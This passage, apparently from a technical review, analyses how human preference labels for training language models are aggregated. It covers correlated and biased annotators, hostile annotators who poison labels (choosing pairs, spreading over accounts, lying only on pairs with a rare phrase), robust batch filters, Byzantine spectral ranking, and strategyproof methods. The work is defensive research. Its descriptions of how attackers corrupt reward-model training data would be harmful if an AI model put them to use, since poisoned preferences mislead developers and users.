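The threshold rises with annotator accuracy, from about 0.09 at p = 0.55 to 0.29 at p = 0.7 and 0.44 at p = 0.9. Below the threshold, a panel's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. Above it, a large panel almost always gives the same answer as the leader, so its accuracy approaches the leader's.

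Suppose annotators who are each right with probability 0.7 copy an equally accurate leader 40 per cent of the time. A panel of nine is then right with probability 0.78, the highest for any panel size. Larger panels do worse. With 101 members the probability is about 0.72, and it keeps falling towards the 0.70 of a single annotator as more are added.

Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extend the result to annotators of unequal competence and to more than two options. The result still holds when some annotators are malicious, as long as the average annotator is more likely to support the right option than any other. For two options, their threshold reduces to the one above. The threshold does not depend on how good the leader is, so below it a large enough panel outvotes even a leader who is always wrong. They study a single leader because this is the worst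 case, and several leaders who all push the same way have the same effect as one.

A panel can cross the threshold even when its votes are only weakly correlated. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is as accurate as the annotators, the correlation between any two votes is c². At p = 0.7, the threshold of c = 0.29 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08. In this model, that small correlation separates panels that approach certainty from panels that end up no better than one annotator.

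The same correlation can be nearly harmless if it arises in another way. Berg (1993) modelled the spread of opinions with urns. Suppose an urn holds seven white balls, which stand for correct votes, and three black ones. Each annotator in turn draws a ball, votes accordingly, and returns it with an extra ball of the same colour. Every vote is correct with probability 0.7, any two votes have a correlation of about 0.09, and a very large panel is right with probability 0.91. In the opinion-leader model, a correlation of 0.09 corresponds to a c of about 0.30, just above the threshold, and a very large panel is right with probability 0.70.

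Kaniovski pointed out in 2010 that individual competence and pairwise correlation do not determine how accurate the majority is, so he calculated the best and worst accuracy compatible with them, as Braha and de Aguiar (2026) report in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*. A developer who measures only how often pairs of annotators agree can be left with a wide range of possible majority accuracies.

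Ladha had proved a lower bound in 1992, which Arrhenius and Markström restate. When all annotators have the same p, above one half, and the average correlation between two votes is r, the bound simplifies to

$$P(\text{majority correct}) \;\ge\; \frac{(p-\tfrac12)^2}{(p-\tfrac12)^2+\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The effective number of votes, n_eff, is the number of independent votes whose share of correct votes would have the same variance as the panel's. For n independent annotators, that variance is p(1−p)/n, and correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n−1)r. Nine votes therefore count as five when r = 0.1 and as 2.6 when r = 0.3. If r stays the same as the panel grows, n_eff never exceeds 1/r, so at r = 0.1 a thousand annotators count as fewer than ten independent ones.

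The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority. In the example with misleading pairs, r is 0.19 and nine votes count as about 3.6. Each further annotator raises the effective number slightly, but accuracy falls after the thirteenth. In the urn and opinion-leader examples, a correlation of 1/11 gives the same ceiling of 11 effective votes. Eleven independent votes at p = 0.7 would be right with probability 0.92, but only the urn comes close to that accuracy.

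Ladha's bound is also loose. For nine independent annotators with p = 0.7, it guarantees an accuracy of 0.63, but the true accuracy is 0.90. Even so, it indicates that correlation is harmless if r shrinks fast enough as the panel grows, because the effective number of votes then rises without limit and the guaranteed accuracy approaches 1.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, generalises this idea to many voting rules. A suitable rule finds the right answer in a large group if the average covariance between voters' errors becomes small as the group grows. Suppose annotators work in teams of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside a team and none between teams. Three annotators are then worth one independent vote, so 300 annotators count as 100. This ratio stays the same however many teams there are, so adding teams still helps. But if all annotators share a taste,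 new teams repeat the same error, and the average covariance does not shrink.

Pivato also finds that majorities can still be accurate when people discuss the question before voting, if nobody has too much influence and people are not too densely connected. Braha and de Aguiar reach a similar result with simulated voters who imitate or contradict each other. Networks with a few highly connected members produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than rings in which people talked mainly to their neighbours. Shared errors would therefore be a greater risk for an annotation firm whose workers all follow the same popular tips forum than for one whose workers talk only to the person at the next desk.

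Annotators' errors can also be negatively correlated, which makes a majority vote more accurate. For example, a panel might have one annotator who is always wrong on arithmetic, one on code and one on history, with each always right on the other two subjects. If the pairs divide equally among these subjects, each annotator is right two-thirds of the time, but the majority is always right because only one annotator errs on any pair. A majority of three independent annotators with the same accuracy would be right 74 per cent of the time. In principle, a developer could therefore gain more from choosing annotators with different weaknesses than from adding similar ones. The benefit is mostly confined to small panels, because the average correlation among n votes cannot fall below −1/(n−1), which is close to zero when n is large.

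Only measurement can show how large these correlations are among real annotators. The calculations also leave out annotators who coordinate on purpose and can choose which pairs to mislabel together.

### Biased comparisons of sets

Comparing sets has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the better source was ahead by half a standard deviation on average, and larger sets helped an unbiased annotator to pick it. Now suppose that the weaker source writes longer answers, and that length adds 0.75 to the annotator's impression of each one. To her, the weaker source looks better by 0.25, and she picks the better source with probability

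$$\Phi\left((0.5-0.75)\sqrt{k/2}\right)$$

The better source wins with probability 0.43 for single answers, 0.38 for sets of three and 0.35 for sets of five, and this probability approaches zero as the sets grow. With single answers, the better source sometimes produces one so good that it wins despite the bias. Larger sets average out this luck, which is the only reason the better source ever wins. They also average out the quirks of individual answers, but not the extra length, because all of the worse source's answers have it.

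A bias smaller than the true gap does less harm. If length adds only 0.3, the probability rises from 0.56 for single answers to 0.62 for sets of five. Larger sets still help, though far less than they would without the bias. Whether they help depends on whether the bias exceeds the gap, and the developer usually knows neither.

The bias then carries over into training. mDPO raises the probability of every answer in a winning set and relies on undeserved increases cancelling out over many prompts. Increases that favour length add up instead, because the longer answers are in most of the winning sets.

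These figures assume that the bias applies in full to every answer. An annotator who sees five padded answers next to five short ones may notice the padding and discount it, in which case larger sets would weaken the bias.

### Finding the bias with trusted labels

Grouping can help even here, because a consistent error is easier to find than a scattered one if the developer has some trusted labels. Suppose experts label 100 pairs drawn at random from the example and never err. Single votes disagree with the experts on about 30 of these pairs, 16 straightforward and 14 misleading, and it is hard to see a pattern in that mixture. Nine-vote majorities disagree with the experts on about 20 pairs, 18 of them misleading. Someone reading through these will soon notice that nearly all of them contain a confident answer with an error in it.

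Grouping makes a shared bias more damaging when it goes unnoticed, but easier to correct once the developer can recognise the misleading pairs. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a voter who discovers that she is wrong more often than right can reverse her opinions. A developer can do the same with majority labels. Reversing the nine-vote majority on misleading pairs makes it right 90 per cent of the time there and raises accuracy over all pairs from 0.80 to 0.96. Reversing single votes on the same pairs gives an overall accuracy of only 0.78.

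The correction depends on the trusted labels being right on the pairs that fool ordinary annotators. Experts who skim the same two answers may well fall for the same confident tone, in which case their labels match the panel's and the error goes undetected. If an answer contains an invented statistic, the expert has to look up the figure, because careful reading alone is not enough to catch it.

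## The case for judging each annotator's labels as a whole

Coordinated annotators, unlike those who merely share a bias, can concentrate false labels on the pairs where errors do the most damage. Several statisticians and computer scientists who study such attacks group labels by annotator, because attackers need many false labels to change the result, and those labels may form a pattern that no honest annotator would produce.

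### Hostile annotators on a panel

Suppose a developer assigns annotators to panels at random, and a share h of them always vote for the worse answer. A vote is then correct only if it comes from an honest annotator who also judges correctly, which has probability (1−h)p. Large panels become reliable if this product is above one half and fail if it is below, so attackers defeat them when

$$h > 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

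The same threshold applied to annotators who copy an opinion leader. If honest annotators never make mistakes, attackers need half the pool. At p = 0.7 they need only 29 per cent, because honest annotators who make mistakes vote the same way as the attackers.

| Hostile share | One vote | Panel of 3 | Panel of 9 | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.793 | 1.000 |
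| 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.590 | 0.645 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.490 | 0.485 | 0.475 | 0.000 |

Attackers can also form a majority of a panel by chance. At h = 0.1, this happens in 2.8 per cent of panels of three, 0.9 per cent of panels of five and 0.09 per cent of panels of nine. But it explains only a small part of the loss of accuracy. Accuracy for panels of three falls by 9 percentage points, mostly because one hostile vote and one honest mistake are enough to outvote the third member.

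Attackers can win a majority on more pairs if annotators can choose which pairs they label. Suppose 10,000 pairs get three votes each, and attackers cast a tenth of the 30,000 votes. Under random assignment, they hold a majority on about 280 pairs. If they choose their pairs, they can put two votes on each of 1,500. With nine votes per pair, the attackers cast 9,000 votes and need five for each pair, so they can win 1,800 pairs by choosing, compared with about 9 under random assignment. With a single vote per pair, they would win only 1,000. In general, if attackers cast a share h of the votes and each pair gets an odd number n of votes, attackers who choose can win a share 2hn/(n+1) of the pairs, which approaches 2h as n grows.

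Random assignment prevents this. A firm that sends tasks to its own annotators can easily arrange it, but a website can't if its visitors write their own prompts and vote on the replies.

### Learning from untrusted batches

The theory of untrusted batches concerns how well a developer can learn a frequency when some of the people supplying data are hostile. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two equally good answers, and 5 per cent of annotators are attackers.

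If each annotator gives one label, an error of order h is unavoidable. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* gives a simple proof that compares two possible populations, each with 5 per cent attackers. In the first, honest people always prefer the longer answer and attackers vote for the shorter one. In the second, honest people prefer the longer answer 95 per cent of the time and attackers vote like everyone else. Either way, 95 per cent of the labels favour the longer answer, so any estimate is at least 2.5 percentage points off for one of the populations, however many people the developer asks.

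This trick fails when each annotator gives 100 labels. In the first population, 95% of annotators always choose the longer answer and the other 5% never do, while in the second, almost everyone chooses the shorter answer a few times.

Now suppose that each honest annotator prefers the longer answer with probability 0.7. If each gives 100 labels, the number favouring the longer answer will vary by chance around 70 with a standard deviation of 4.6, so most honest totals fall between 61 and 79. If the attackers always choose the shorter answer, the average over all labels drops to 66.5 per cent, an error of 3.5 points. But the median annotator's total moves by only about a third of a point, because an attacker's total of zero affects the median no more than any other total below it.

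Attackers who want to escape notice have to stay near the honest range. If they all report 61, they pull the average down by 5 per cent of 9 points, or about 0.45 points. This illustrates the main result of Qiao and Valiant, that the unavoidable error shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With h = 0.05 and m = 100, this is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for m = 1. Four times as many labels per annotator would halve it.

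The square root comes from how differences add up over a batch. If two populations differ by a small amount α in how often they choose the longer answer, their batches of m labels differ by about α√m. Attackers control only a share h of the batches, so they can hide the difference only if α√m is no larger than about h. Qiao and Valiant use this to prove a lower bound by constructing two populations. For h = 0.05 and m = 100, honest annotators choose the longer answer 49.8 per cent of the time in one population and 50.2 per cent in the other. The attackers in each population supply exactly those batches that would be more common in the other, which makes the combined data identical. Any method is therefore off by at least 0.18 percentage points for one of the populations, even with infinitely many annotators.

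Qiao and Valiant's guarantee is much weaker than half a point. Their proof covers hostile shares h below 1 in 900, and for a question with two answers it bounds the error by 60h/√m. At m = 100 labels per annotator, that bound is 6h, whereas attackers can cause an error of at most h in a plain average. The bound beats the plain average only when each annotator gives more than 3,600 labels. The example with 5 per cent attackers therefore shows how fast the error can shrink, but no theorem guarantees that accuracy for a project of this size.

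### How the filters work

For a question with two answers, Qiao and Valiant's method counts how often each annotator chose the longer answer and looks for a frequency that would explain all but a few of the totals. With more possible outcomes, it repeats this for every set of outcomes, and 20 outcomes have about a million sets. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, avoid this exhaustive search by looking for a large group of annotators whose answers vary no more than expected by chance. The computing time for their method grows much more slowly with the number of outcomes.

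*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, from the same year, gives a faster filter whose error is nearly the best possible. The filter first looks for a set of outcomes on which annotators' frequencies vary more than they should by chance. How much they should vary depends on how evenly the question splits. If each annotator gives 100 labels, honest annotators' frequencies have a standard deviation of 5 points on an evenly split question but only 2.2 points on one that splits 95 to 5, so a spread of 4 points would be normal for the first question and suspicious for the second.

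The filter then scores each annotator on that set of outcomes. Annotators close to the median score zero, and the others score the square of their distance from it. The filter deletes annotators at random, favoring those with high scores for deletion, until the total score is low enough, and then looks for another suspicious set. Chen, Li and Moitra (2020), in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*, use a version that reduces the weight of suspicious batches instead of deleting them.

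According to the proof, each deletion removes an attacker with probability at least 0.95, and the filter very probably keeps all but a fraction h/6 of the honest annotators. In simulations with 1,000 samples per batch, the filter was nearly as accurate as a method that was given the identity of the hostile batches. But the proof uses very cautious settings. With 100 labels per annotator and h = 0.05, "close to the median" means within 72 percentage points, so if the median is 70 per cent, even an annotator who never chooses the longer answer scores zero. The simulations used parameters from a small trial run.

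Estimating a frequency is also much easier than training a reward model. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, come closer with a version for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. A comparison has this form if the input is a pair of answers and the class records which one is better. The extra error that attackers cause again shrinks roughly as h/√m, but the number of annotators required grows with the classifier's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and h = 0.05, that number is on the order of 1,000/0.05², or 400,000, before constants and logarithms. The neural networks used as reward models are far more flexible than that. Jain and Orlitsky give a fast algorithm only for inputs that are single numbers.

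Methods designed for preference data have mostly dealt with individual labels instead. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers. Their method can treat any label as corrupted, but a penalty applies each time, so it does this only for labels that fit badly. They prove that it learns the true reward if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, 100 bad labels in 10,000 might become 1,000 in a million. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who supply 5 per cent of the labels however large the dataset is. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) defends DPO against a limited number of flipped labels. It describes robustness to deliberate attacks as a gap in research on training from a fixed set of preference data.

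### The floor when honest annotators differ

So far, all honest annotators have had the same 70 per cent tendency to choose the longer answer. In reality, one may choose it 60 per cent of the time and another 80. Qiao and Valiant allow each honest annotator's own frequency to differ from the population's by up to η. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is then at least

$$\eta+\frac{h}{2\sqrt{2m}}$$

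If η is 3 percentage points, the error can be 3 points or more even with unlimited labels from every annotator. In the proof, this worst case arises when all honest annotators deviate from the population in the same direction. Comparing annotators with each other cannot reveal this shared bias.

If honest differences cancel out on average, the floor is lower, but attackers can still pose as honest people with unusual tastes. Suppose honest annotators' tendencies have a standard deviation of 10 points around a mean of 70 per cent. With 100 labels each, their observed frequencies have a standard deviation of 11 points. If 5 per cent of annotators are attackers who stay two standard deviations below the mean, at 48 per cent, they shift the result by 5 per cent of 22 points, or 1.1 points. Unlimited labels would only reduce the shift to 1.0 point, because the remaining spread reflects real differences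 between people.

### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) applies the same idea to comparisons. In computer science, a Byzantine participant is one that may behave in any way, including conspiring with others. The task is to rank N items, each with a hidden weight w. Honest annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so they prefer item i to item j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). Byzantine annotators know the true weights, the honest votes and the ranking method, and one person may direct them all. The developer decides who labels which pair before any votes come in.

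They set out to protect Rank Centrality, a form of spectral ranking that scores items using a random walk between them. Each step picks a random opponent of the current item and moves there with a probability equal to the opponent's share of the votes between the two. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run, which is highest for the strongest items. For two items with weights of 3 and 1, the stronger wins 75 per cent of honest votes, so the walk spends 75 per cent of its time there.

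If 20 per cent of annotators always vote for the weaker item, the stronger item's share of votes falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 per cent, so the weights appear to be 1.5 to 1. With honest annotators, the error of Rank Centrality shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. But Datar and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of annotators votes against the true order, the error stays above a fixed level for some sets of weights.

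Their remedy is to remove suspicious annotators before running Rank Centrality:

1. For each item, pick n annotators at random and ask each of them to compare it with all of its d opponents.
2. Split the opponents into two groups, and give each annotator a total: her votes for the item against the first group, minus her votes for it against the second.
3. Find the median total, and flag every annotator whose total is far from it.
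4. If the number of flagged annotators is too large to be chance, remove their votes on this item.
5. Repeat for every possible split of the opponents.

The splits are needed because an attacker's overall record can look ordinary. Suppose an item has ten opponents, and a typical honest annotator votes for it once against the five strongest and four times against the five weakest. An attacker votes for it against all five of the strongest and none of the weakest. Both give it five votes out of ten. But if the strongest opponents form the first group, votes for the item minus votes against it in that group come to 1 − 4 = −3 for the honest annotator and 5 − 0 = 5 for the attacker.

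The filter is not meant to identify every attacker. An annotator who votes strangely but barely affects an item's score can stay, which Datar and colleagues consider an advantage because her other votes may be useful. The filter also removes flagged annotators only when there are too many of them, so a few eccentrics can stay.

Checking every split quickly becomes impossible, because an item with 69 opponents has about 6 × 10²⁰ splits. A faster version divides the opponents into small buckets and checks the splits within each bucket. For 1,000 items, each bucket holds about ten opponents, and ten opponents have 1,024 splits.

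### What the ranking guarantee requires

For the faster version, with b as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, Datar and colleagues prove that the relative error of the scores is very probably at most

$$480\,b^{5/2}\,\max\left(\frac{\log N}{n},\ \sqrt{\frac{\log\log N}{\log N}}\right)$$

This holds for any hostile share below one half, provided that each pair receives enough votes:

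$$n \ge \frac{18\,(2+C/8)\,\log N}{(1-2h)^2}$$

C is a constant that also sets how many opponents each item has and how certain the result is. With C = 1, 1,000 items and h = 0.1, each pair needs at least 413 votes. That minimum rises to about 1,650 at h = 0.3 and 6,600 at h = 0.4. By comparison, the public preference data set HelpSteer3-Preference had three to five annotators per pair. Each of the 1,000 items would also need about 69 opponents, so even at h = 0.1 the ranking would take about 14 million labels.

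These numbers are still too low, because with C = 1 and 1,000 items the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will succeed. The error bound is also uninformative at this scale. It exceeds 250, while ignoring the votes and giving every item the same score would produce a relative error of at most 1. The theorem shows that the error approaches zero as the number of items grows, but we can learn little from it about rankings of practical size.

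The filter's settings have a similar problem. With ten opponents in a bucket and 413 votes per pair, it flags only annotators who are more than 27 votes from the median. Two annotators can differ by at most ten votes over ten comparisons, so it cannot flag anyone. Datar and colleagues calculate that the filter as specified would take effect only above about 10²¹ items. For their experiments, they adjusted the settings by hand, which lowers the threshold for ten opponents to about four votes.

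With these looser settings, the filter worked well on simulated data with 200 items and 100 votes per pair. Attackers either voted against the true order or all followed the same arbitrary order. The table shows the agreement between the estimated and true rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what a random order would score.

| Hostile share | Against true order: Rank Centrality | Against true order: with filter | Arbitrary order: Rank Centrality | Arbitrary order: with filter |
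|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The results on real preferences were mixed. Datar and colleagues used a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and added simulated attackers. The filter raised agreement from 0.38 to 0.51 when 20 per cent voted against the true order, but lowered it slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65, when the same number followed an arbitrary order. The test favoured Rank Centrality, because the researchers treated its scores on the clean data as the true ones. They chose complete rankings because most data sets do not record who cast each vote, or do not have the same person compare one item with many others.

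Data for reward models rarely have this structure either, because each prompt usually has its own answers and each answer appears in only a few comparisons. Leaderboards that rank a fixed list of chatbots come closer to it.

### Why one half is the limit

Datar and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed for all weights if at least half of the annotators are hostile. Suppose 500 annotators vote as if the first half of the items were better, and another 500 as if the second half were. Either group could be the honest one and the other hostile. The votes are the same in both cases, so any method treats them alike. To find the right weights more than half the time in both cases, a method would sometimes have to give an answer close to two very different sets of weights at once, which is impossible. Adding more attackers doesn't make the task easier, because the proof still works if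 the developer knows who the extra ones are and ignores them.

A filter can in principle work up to this limit, whereas a panel vote fails when 29 per cent of annotators are hostile and p = 0.7. In a panel, an honest mistake counts the same as a hostile vote. Over many labels, honest annotators share a pattern even if each of them is often wrong, and the filter is designed to detect that pattern.

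If more than half of the annotators are adversarial, the developer needs something other than the votes. Qiao and Valiant point to two approaches from earlier work. The method can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, or the developer can supply a small amount of trusted data.

### Attackers who only reverse their votes

Attackers are much easier to handle if they follow a known rule. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, assume that a hostile annotator judges like an honest one and then reverses her vote. If honest annotators prefer A 75 per cent of the time, hostile ones prefer it 25 per cent of the time. When the hostile share h is known, the developer can recover the honest share from the observed share y:

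$$\frac{y-h}{1-2h}$$

At h = 0.2, the observed share is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and the formula returns 0.75 without any information about who gave which label.

The number of comparisons needed to find the top items grows as 1/(1−2h)², where h is the share of hostile annotators. Compared with having no hostile annotators, that is 1.6 times as many comparisons at h = 0.1 and 25 times as many at h = 0.4. If the hostile annotators clicked at random instead, the factor at h = 0.4 would be only 2.8. When h is unknown, Suh and colleagues first estimate it from the data. Their bound then grows as 1/(1−2h)⁴, a factor of 625 at h = 0.4, though they leave open whether a better method could avoid this.

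The correction assumes that attackers reverse their votes, so attackers who vote differently can defeat it. Suppose honest annotators prefer A 55 per cent of the time, and the 20 per cent of annotators who are hostile all vote for B. The observed share for A is 0.44, and the formula turns it into 0.40, so B appears better. Datar and colleagues allow attackers to vote in any way, and they call the assumption of reversed votes significantly weaker than their own.

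### New accounts, patient attackers and honest minorities

Judging annotators by their batches assumes that attackers cannot create new accounts at will. Suppose 1,000 honest people give 100 labels each and an attacker gives 5,000. If he spreads his labels over 50 accounts, he controls about 5 per cent of the accounts, and each has 100 labels to examine. If he uses 5,000 accounts, he controls 83 per cent of them, and each of his has a single label to examine. A method that weighs accounts equally then fails. The developer could ignore accounts with fewer than 100 labels, but on a public website this would also exclude most honest visitors. It would also not stop an attacker who can create 1,100 accounts and give 100 labels from each, since he would control a majority of the accounts.

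Another approach is to count forged votes instead of hostile accounts. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates how many corrupted votes a leaderboard ranking can withstand, even if the attackers watch the published results and attack in bursts. On Arena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots, the method certified some rankings against about 2,000 forged votes. The guarantee holds whether those votes come from one account or 2,000. But it covers a ranking of a few chatbots with many votes each, while a reward model is trained on pairs that may have only one vote each.

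Patient attackers keep their accounts and label most pairs honestly. Suppose an attacker gives 100 labels, five of them on pairs that contain a certain phrase, and lies only on those five. If honest annotators are right 70 per cent of the time, the attacker's expected accuracy falls from 70 to 66.5 per cent, well within the normal variation. The developer can spot the lies only by looking at the pairs with that phrase. An honest annotator has about a 0.24 per cent chance (0.3⁵) of getting all five wrong. If 50 of 1,000 annotators are attackers of this kind, the developer would expect to find all five labels wrong for those 50 and for two or three honest annotators.

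The filters examine many subsets of the data to find such patterns, but only the labels inside the affected subset help. For pairs with the phrase, m is 5 instead of 100, so h/√m rises from 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. If the phrase is so rare that each annotator sees it once, m is 1, and batches give no protection on those pairs. Attackers can also keep their false answers closer to honest ones. In the simulations for *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, attackers did the most harm at a moderate distance from honest answers, because those farther away were easy to detect and those very close barely changed the result.

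Filters can also misclassify honest minorities as attackers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference, as when one user wants a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose. Suppose 92 per cent of annotators choose the longer answer 70 per cent of the time, and the other 8 per cent choose it only 20 per cent of the time. If each annotator provides 100 labels, the two groups' rates hardly overlap. A filter that works as intended removes the smaller group, which raises the estimated preference for the longer answer from 66 to 70 per cent.

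That is the right result if the smaller group is hostile. If they are honest people who prefer short answers, 66 per cent was correct and the filter caused the error. The labels are the same in both cases, so analysing them cannot show whether the group is hostile or honest. The proof that deletions rarely affect honest annotators does not help here, because it assumes that all honest annotators have nearly the same tendencies. Including the minority would mean raising η to 46 percentage points, which would make the guarantee useless.

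The method can even be intended to limit the influence of small groups. Chen and colleagues (2019) give the example of estimating demand for a product across different groups of buyers, where robustness means that no small fraction of the groups can shift the estimate much. This may be reasonable when estimating a typical demand curve, but it is harder to justify when the annotators are supposed to represent a population, because the filter then removes some people's influence for disagreeing with the rest.

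Trusted labels only partly help to distinguish attackers from honest people with unusual tastes. A developer could test the suspicious group on pairs with a checkable answer, such as two programs when only one runs. Honest people with unusual tastes would pass, and attackers who lie on everything would fail. But attackers who tell the truth wherever someone might check would also pass.

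## Annotators who misreport to steer the result

Unlike an attacker, an annotator who wants a model that suits her misreports only when doing so gets her a model she likes better. For example, if she mildly prefers short answers and knows that most of her colleagues prefer long ones, she may label as if she strongly disliked long answers. A developer can look for a training method that removes the benefit of misreporting.

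A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever labels the others give. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt this definition to noisy labels by requiring that honest labelling always benefit her at least as much, on average, as labelling from made-up preferences. A method is ε-strategyproof if she can gain at most ε by misreporting.

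### Why exaggeration pays

Annotators can exaggerate even when each label only records which answer is better, because how consistently they choose an answer indicates how strongly they prefer it. An annotator whose scores for two answers differ by 1 would pick the higher-scored one about 73 times in 100 if she labeled honestly. If she picks it every time, her preference looks much stronger than it is. If she is one of five annotators who label equally often, this raises that answer's share of the pooled labels by more than 5 percentage points.

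Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that such exaggeration always benefits the annotator when a developer pools noisy labels, and that exaggerating more always benefits her more. They assume that the model later faces the same mix of questions, and that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of an answer's features. An annotator can exaggerate no further only when she picks her preferred answer every time. If all annotators label this way, pooled training becomes strategyproof in their setting, where the model chooses between only two options.

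When there are more than two possible answers, an annotator can also gain by labelling pairs the wrong way round. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each comparison it wins. Suppose two annotators rank four answers A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. If each labels all six pairs honestly, A wins eight comparisons and B wins seven. If the third annotator falsely labels C and D as better than A, A drops to six wins and B, her favourite, comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that developers should design incentives, sampling and aggregation together, with such manipulation in mind.

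Fitting a separate reward function for each annotator and averaging them does not stop an annotator from steering the result by misreporting. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, answer A scores 0.5 on each of two features, say clarity and humour, and answer B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on humour. Ana cares only about clarity and Ben only about humour. The average reward is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so the model learns to give A. But if Ana pretends to dislike humour as much as Ben likes it, humour cancels out of the average. A's average reward drops to 0.25 while B's stays at 0.375, so the model learns to give B, and Ana gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie also succeeds when the method maximises the benefit of the worst-off annotator.

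A single annotator can destroy almost all of the benefit. Suppose 100 annotators mildly prefer accurate answers, and one gains slightly from an inaccurate answer that happens to be full of emoji. Nobody cares about emoji, but she reports the strongest preference for them that the method allows, and the average reward then favours the inaccurate answer. The example only works because each of the other annotators' preferences is about a hundredth as strong as the one she claims, so a tighter limit on the strength of reported preferences would reduce the damage.

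### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every fully strategyproof method performs badly in some cases. Let k be the number of annotators, as in their paper, and scale benefits so that the best model gives an average of 1. In the worst case, a strategyproof method loses at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

This is 0.8 for five annotators and 0.99 for a hundred, and more labels do not reduce it.

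The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. If a voting rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates can win, it must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The argument runs as follows:

1. Turn an election into a training problem with a single prompt and one possible answer per candidate. Each annotator gets a benefit of 1 from her favourite, slightly less than 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest.
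2. Treat the answer that the trained model gives as the winner. If annotators cannot gain by lying, neither can voters, so the method must be a dictatorship or restrict itself to two possible winners.
3. If it is a dictatorship, suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and agrees on another answer, which is the dictator's second choice. The dictator's favourite gives an average benefit of about 1/k, and the other answer gives almost 1.
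4. If only two answers can ever win, suppose everyone ranks two different answers at the top. Nearly all the benefit is then lost.

Choosing the winner by lottery does not avoid the loss. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose every annotator has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice. A randomly chosen dictator picks an answer that benefits only her, although the second choice would benefit everyone almost as much as their own favourite would. With enough candidates, the two-candidate rules will hardly ever pick that second choice either.

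Real disagreements may be milder than this. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. People gain nothing by lying under this rule, because a person's report matters only when she is picked. In theory the rule can lose almost all of the best achievable benefit over choosing at random, but on four data sets of human choices it lost between 15.7 and 41.8 per cent. The loss was lowest for choices between kidney patients, where people split about 83 to 17 on an average question, and highest for trolley problems, where the split was about 70 to 30. For answers from language models it was 26 per cent.

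Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that voting is strategyproof if the model chooses between only two options and a vote settles each question separately. A voter can then only hurt herself by voting for the option she likes less. Majority labels fit this description. They also remove the reward for exaggeration, because each annotator has one vote however strongly she feels. But a chatbot chooses among countless possible answers to each prompt, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again when there are three or more possible winners.

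### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting what models can do. They describe each answer by d known features, and each annotator's reward by d weights, one per feature. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's m labels.
2. Draw a confidence set around each fit, containing all the weights that are plausible given her labels.
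3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each annotator, and take the median weight for each feature separately. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a set of plausible medians.
4. For each model that training could produce, find the lowest score that any plausible median gives it. Choose the model whose lowest score is highest.

Suppose five annotators place weights of −2, −1, −1, −0.5 and +1 on length, so four prefer shorter answers. The fifth exaggerates her weight to +10 by choosing the longer answer almost every time.

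| | Honest labels | Fifth annotator reports +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Median weight | −1 | −1 |

If the developer uses the mean, her lie makes the model's responses as long as possible instead of as short as possible. The median does not change, because her true weight was already above it.

The method chooses more cautiously when the confidence sets are wider. If each weight is uncertain by ±0.3, the plausible medians run from −1.3 to −0.7, and the method chooses the shortest answers. If each weight is uncertain by ±1.2, the plausible medians run from −2.2 to +0.2. Short answers could then be slightly worse than average and long ones much worse, so the method chooses medium length.

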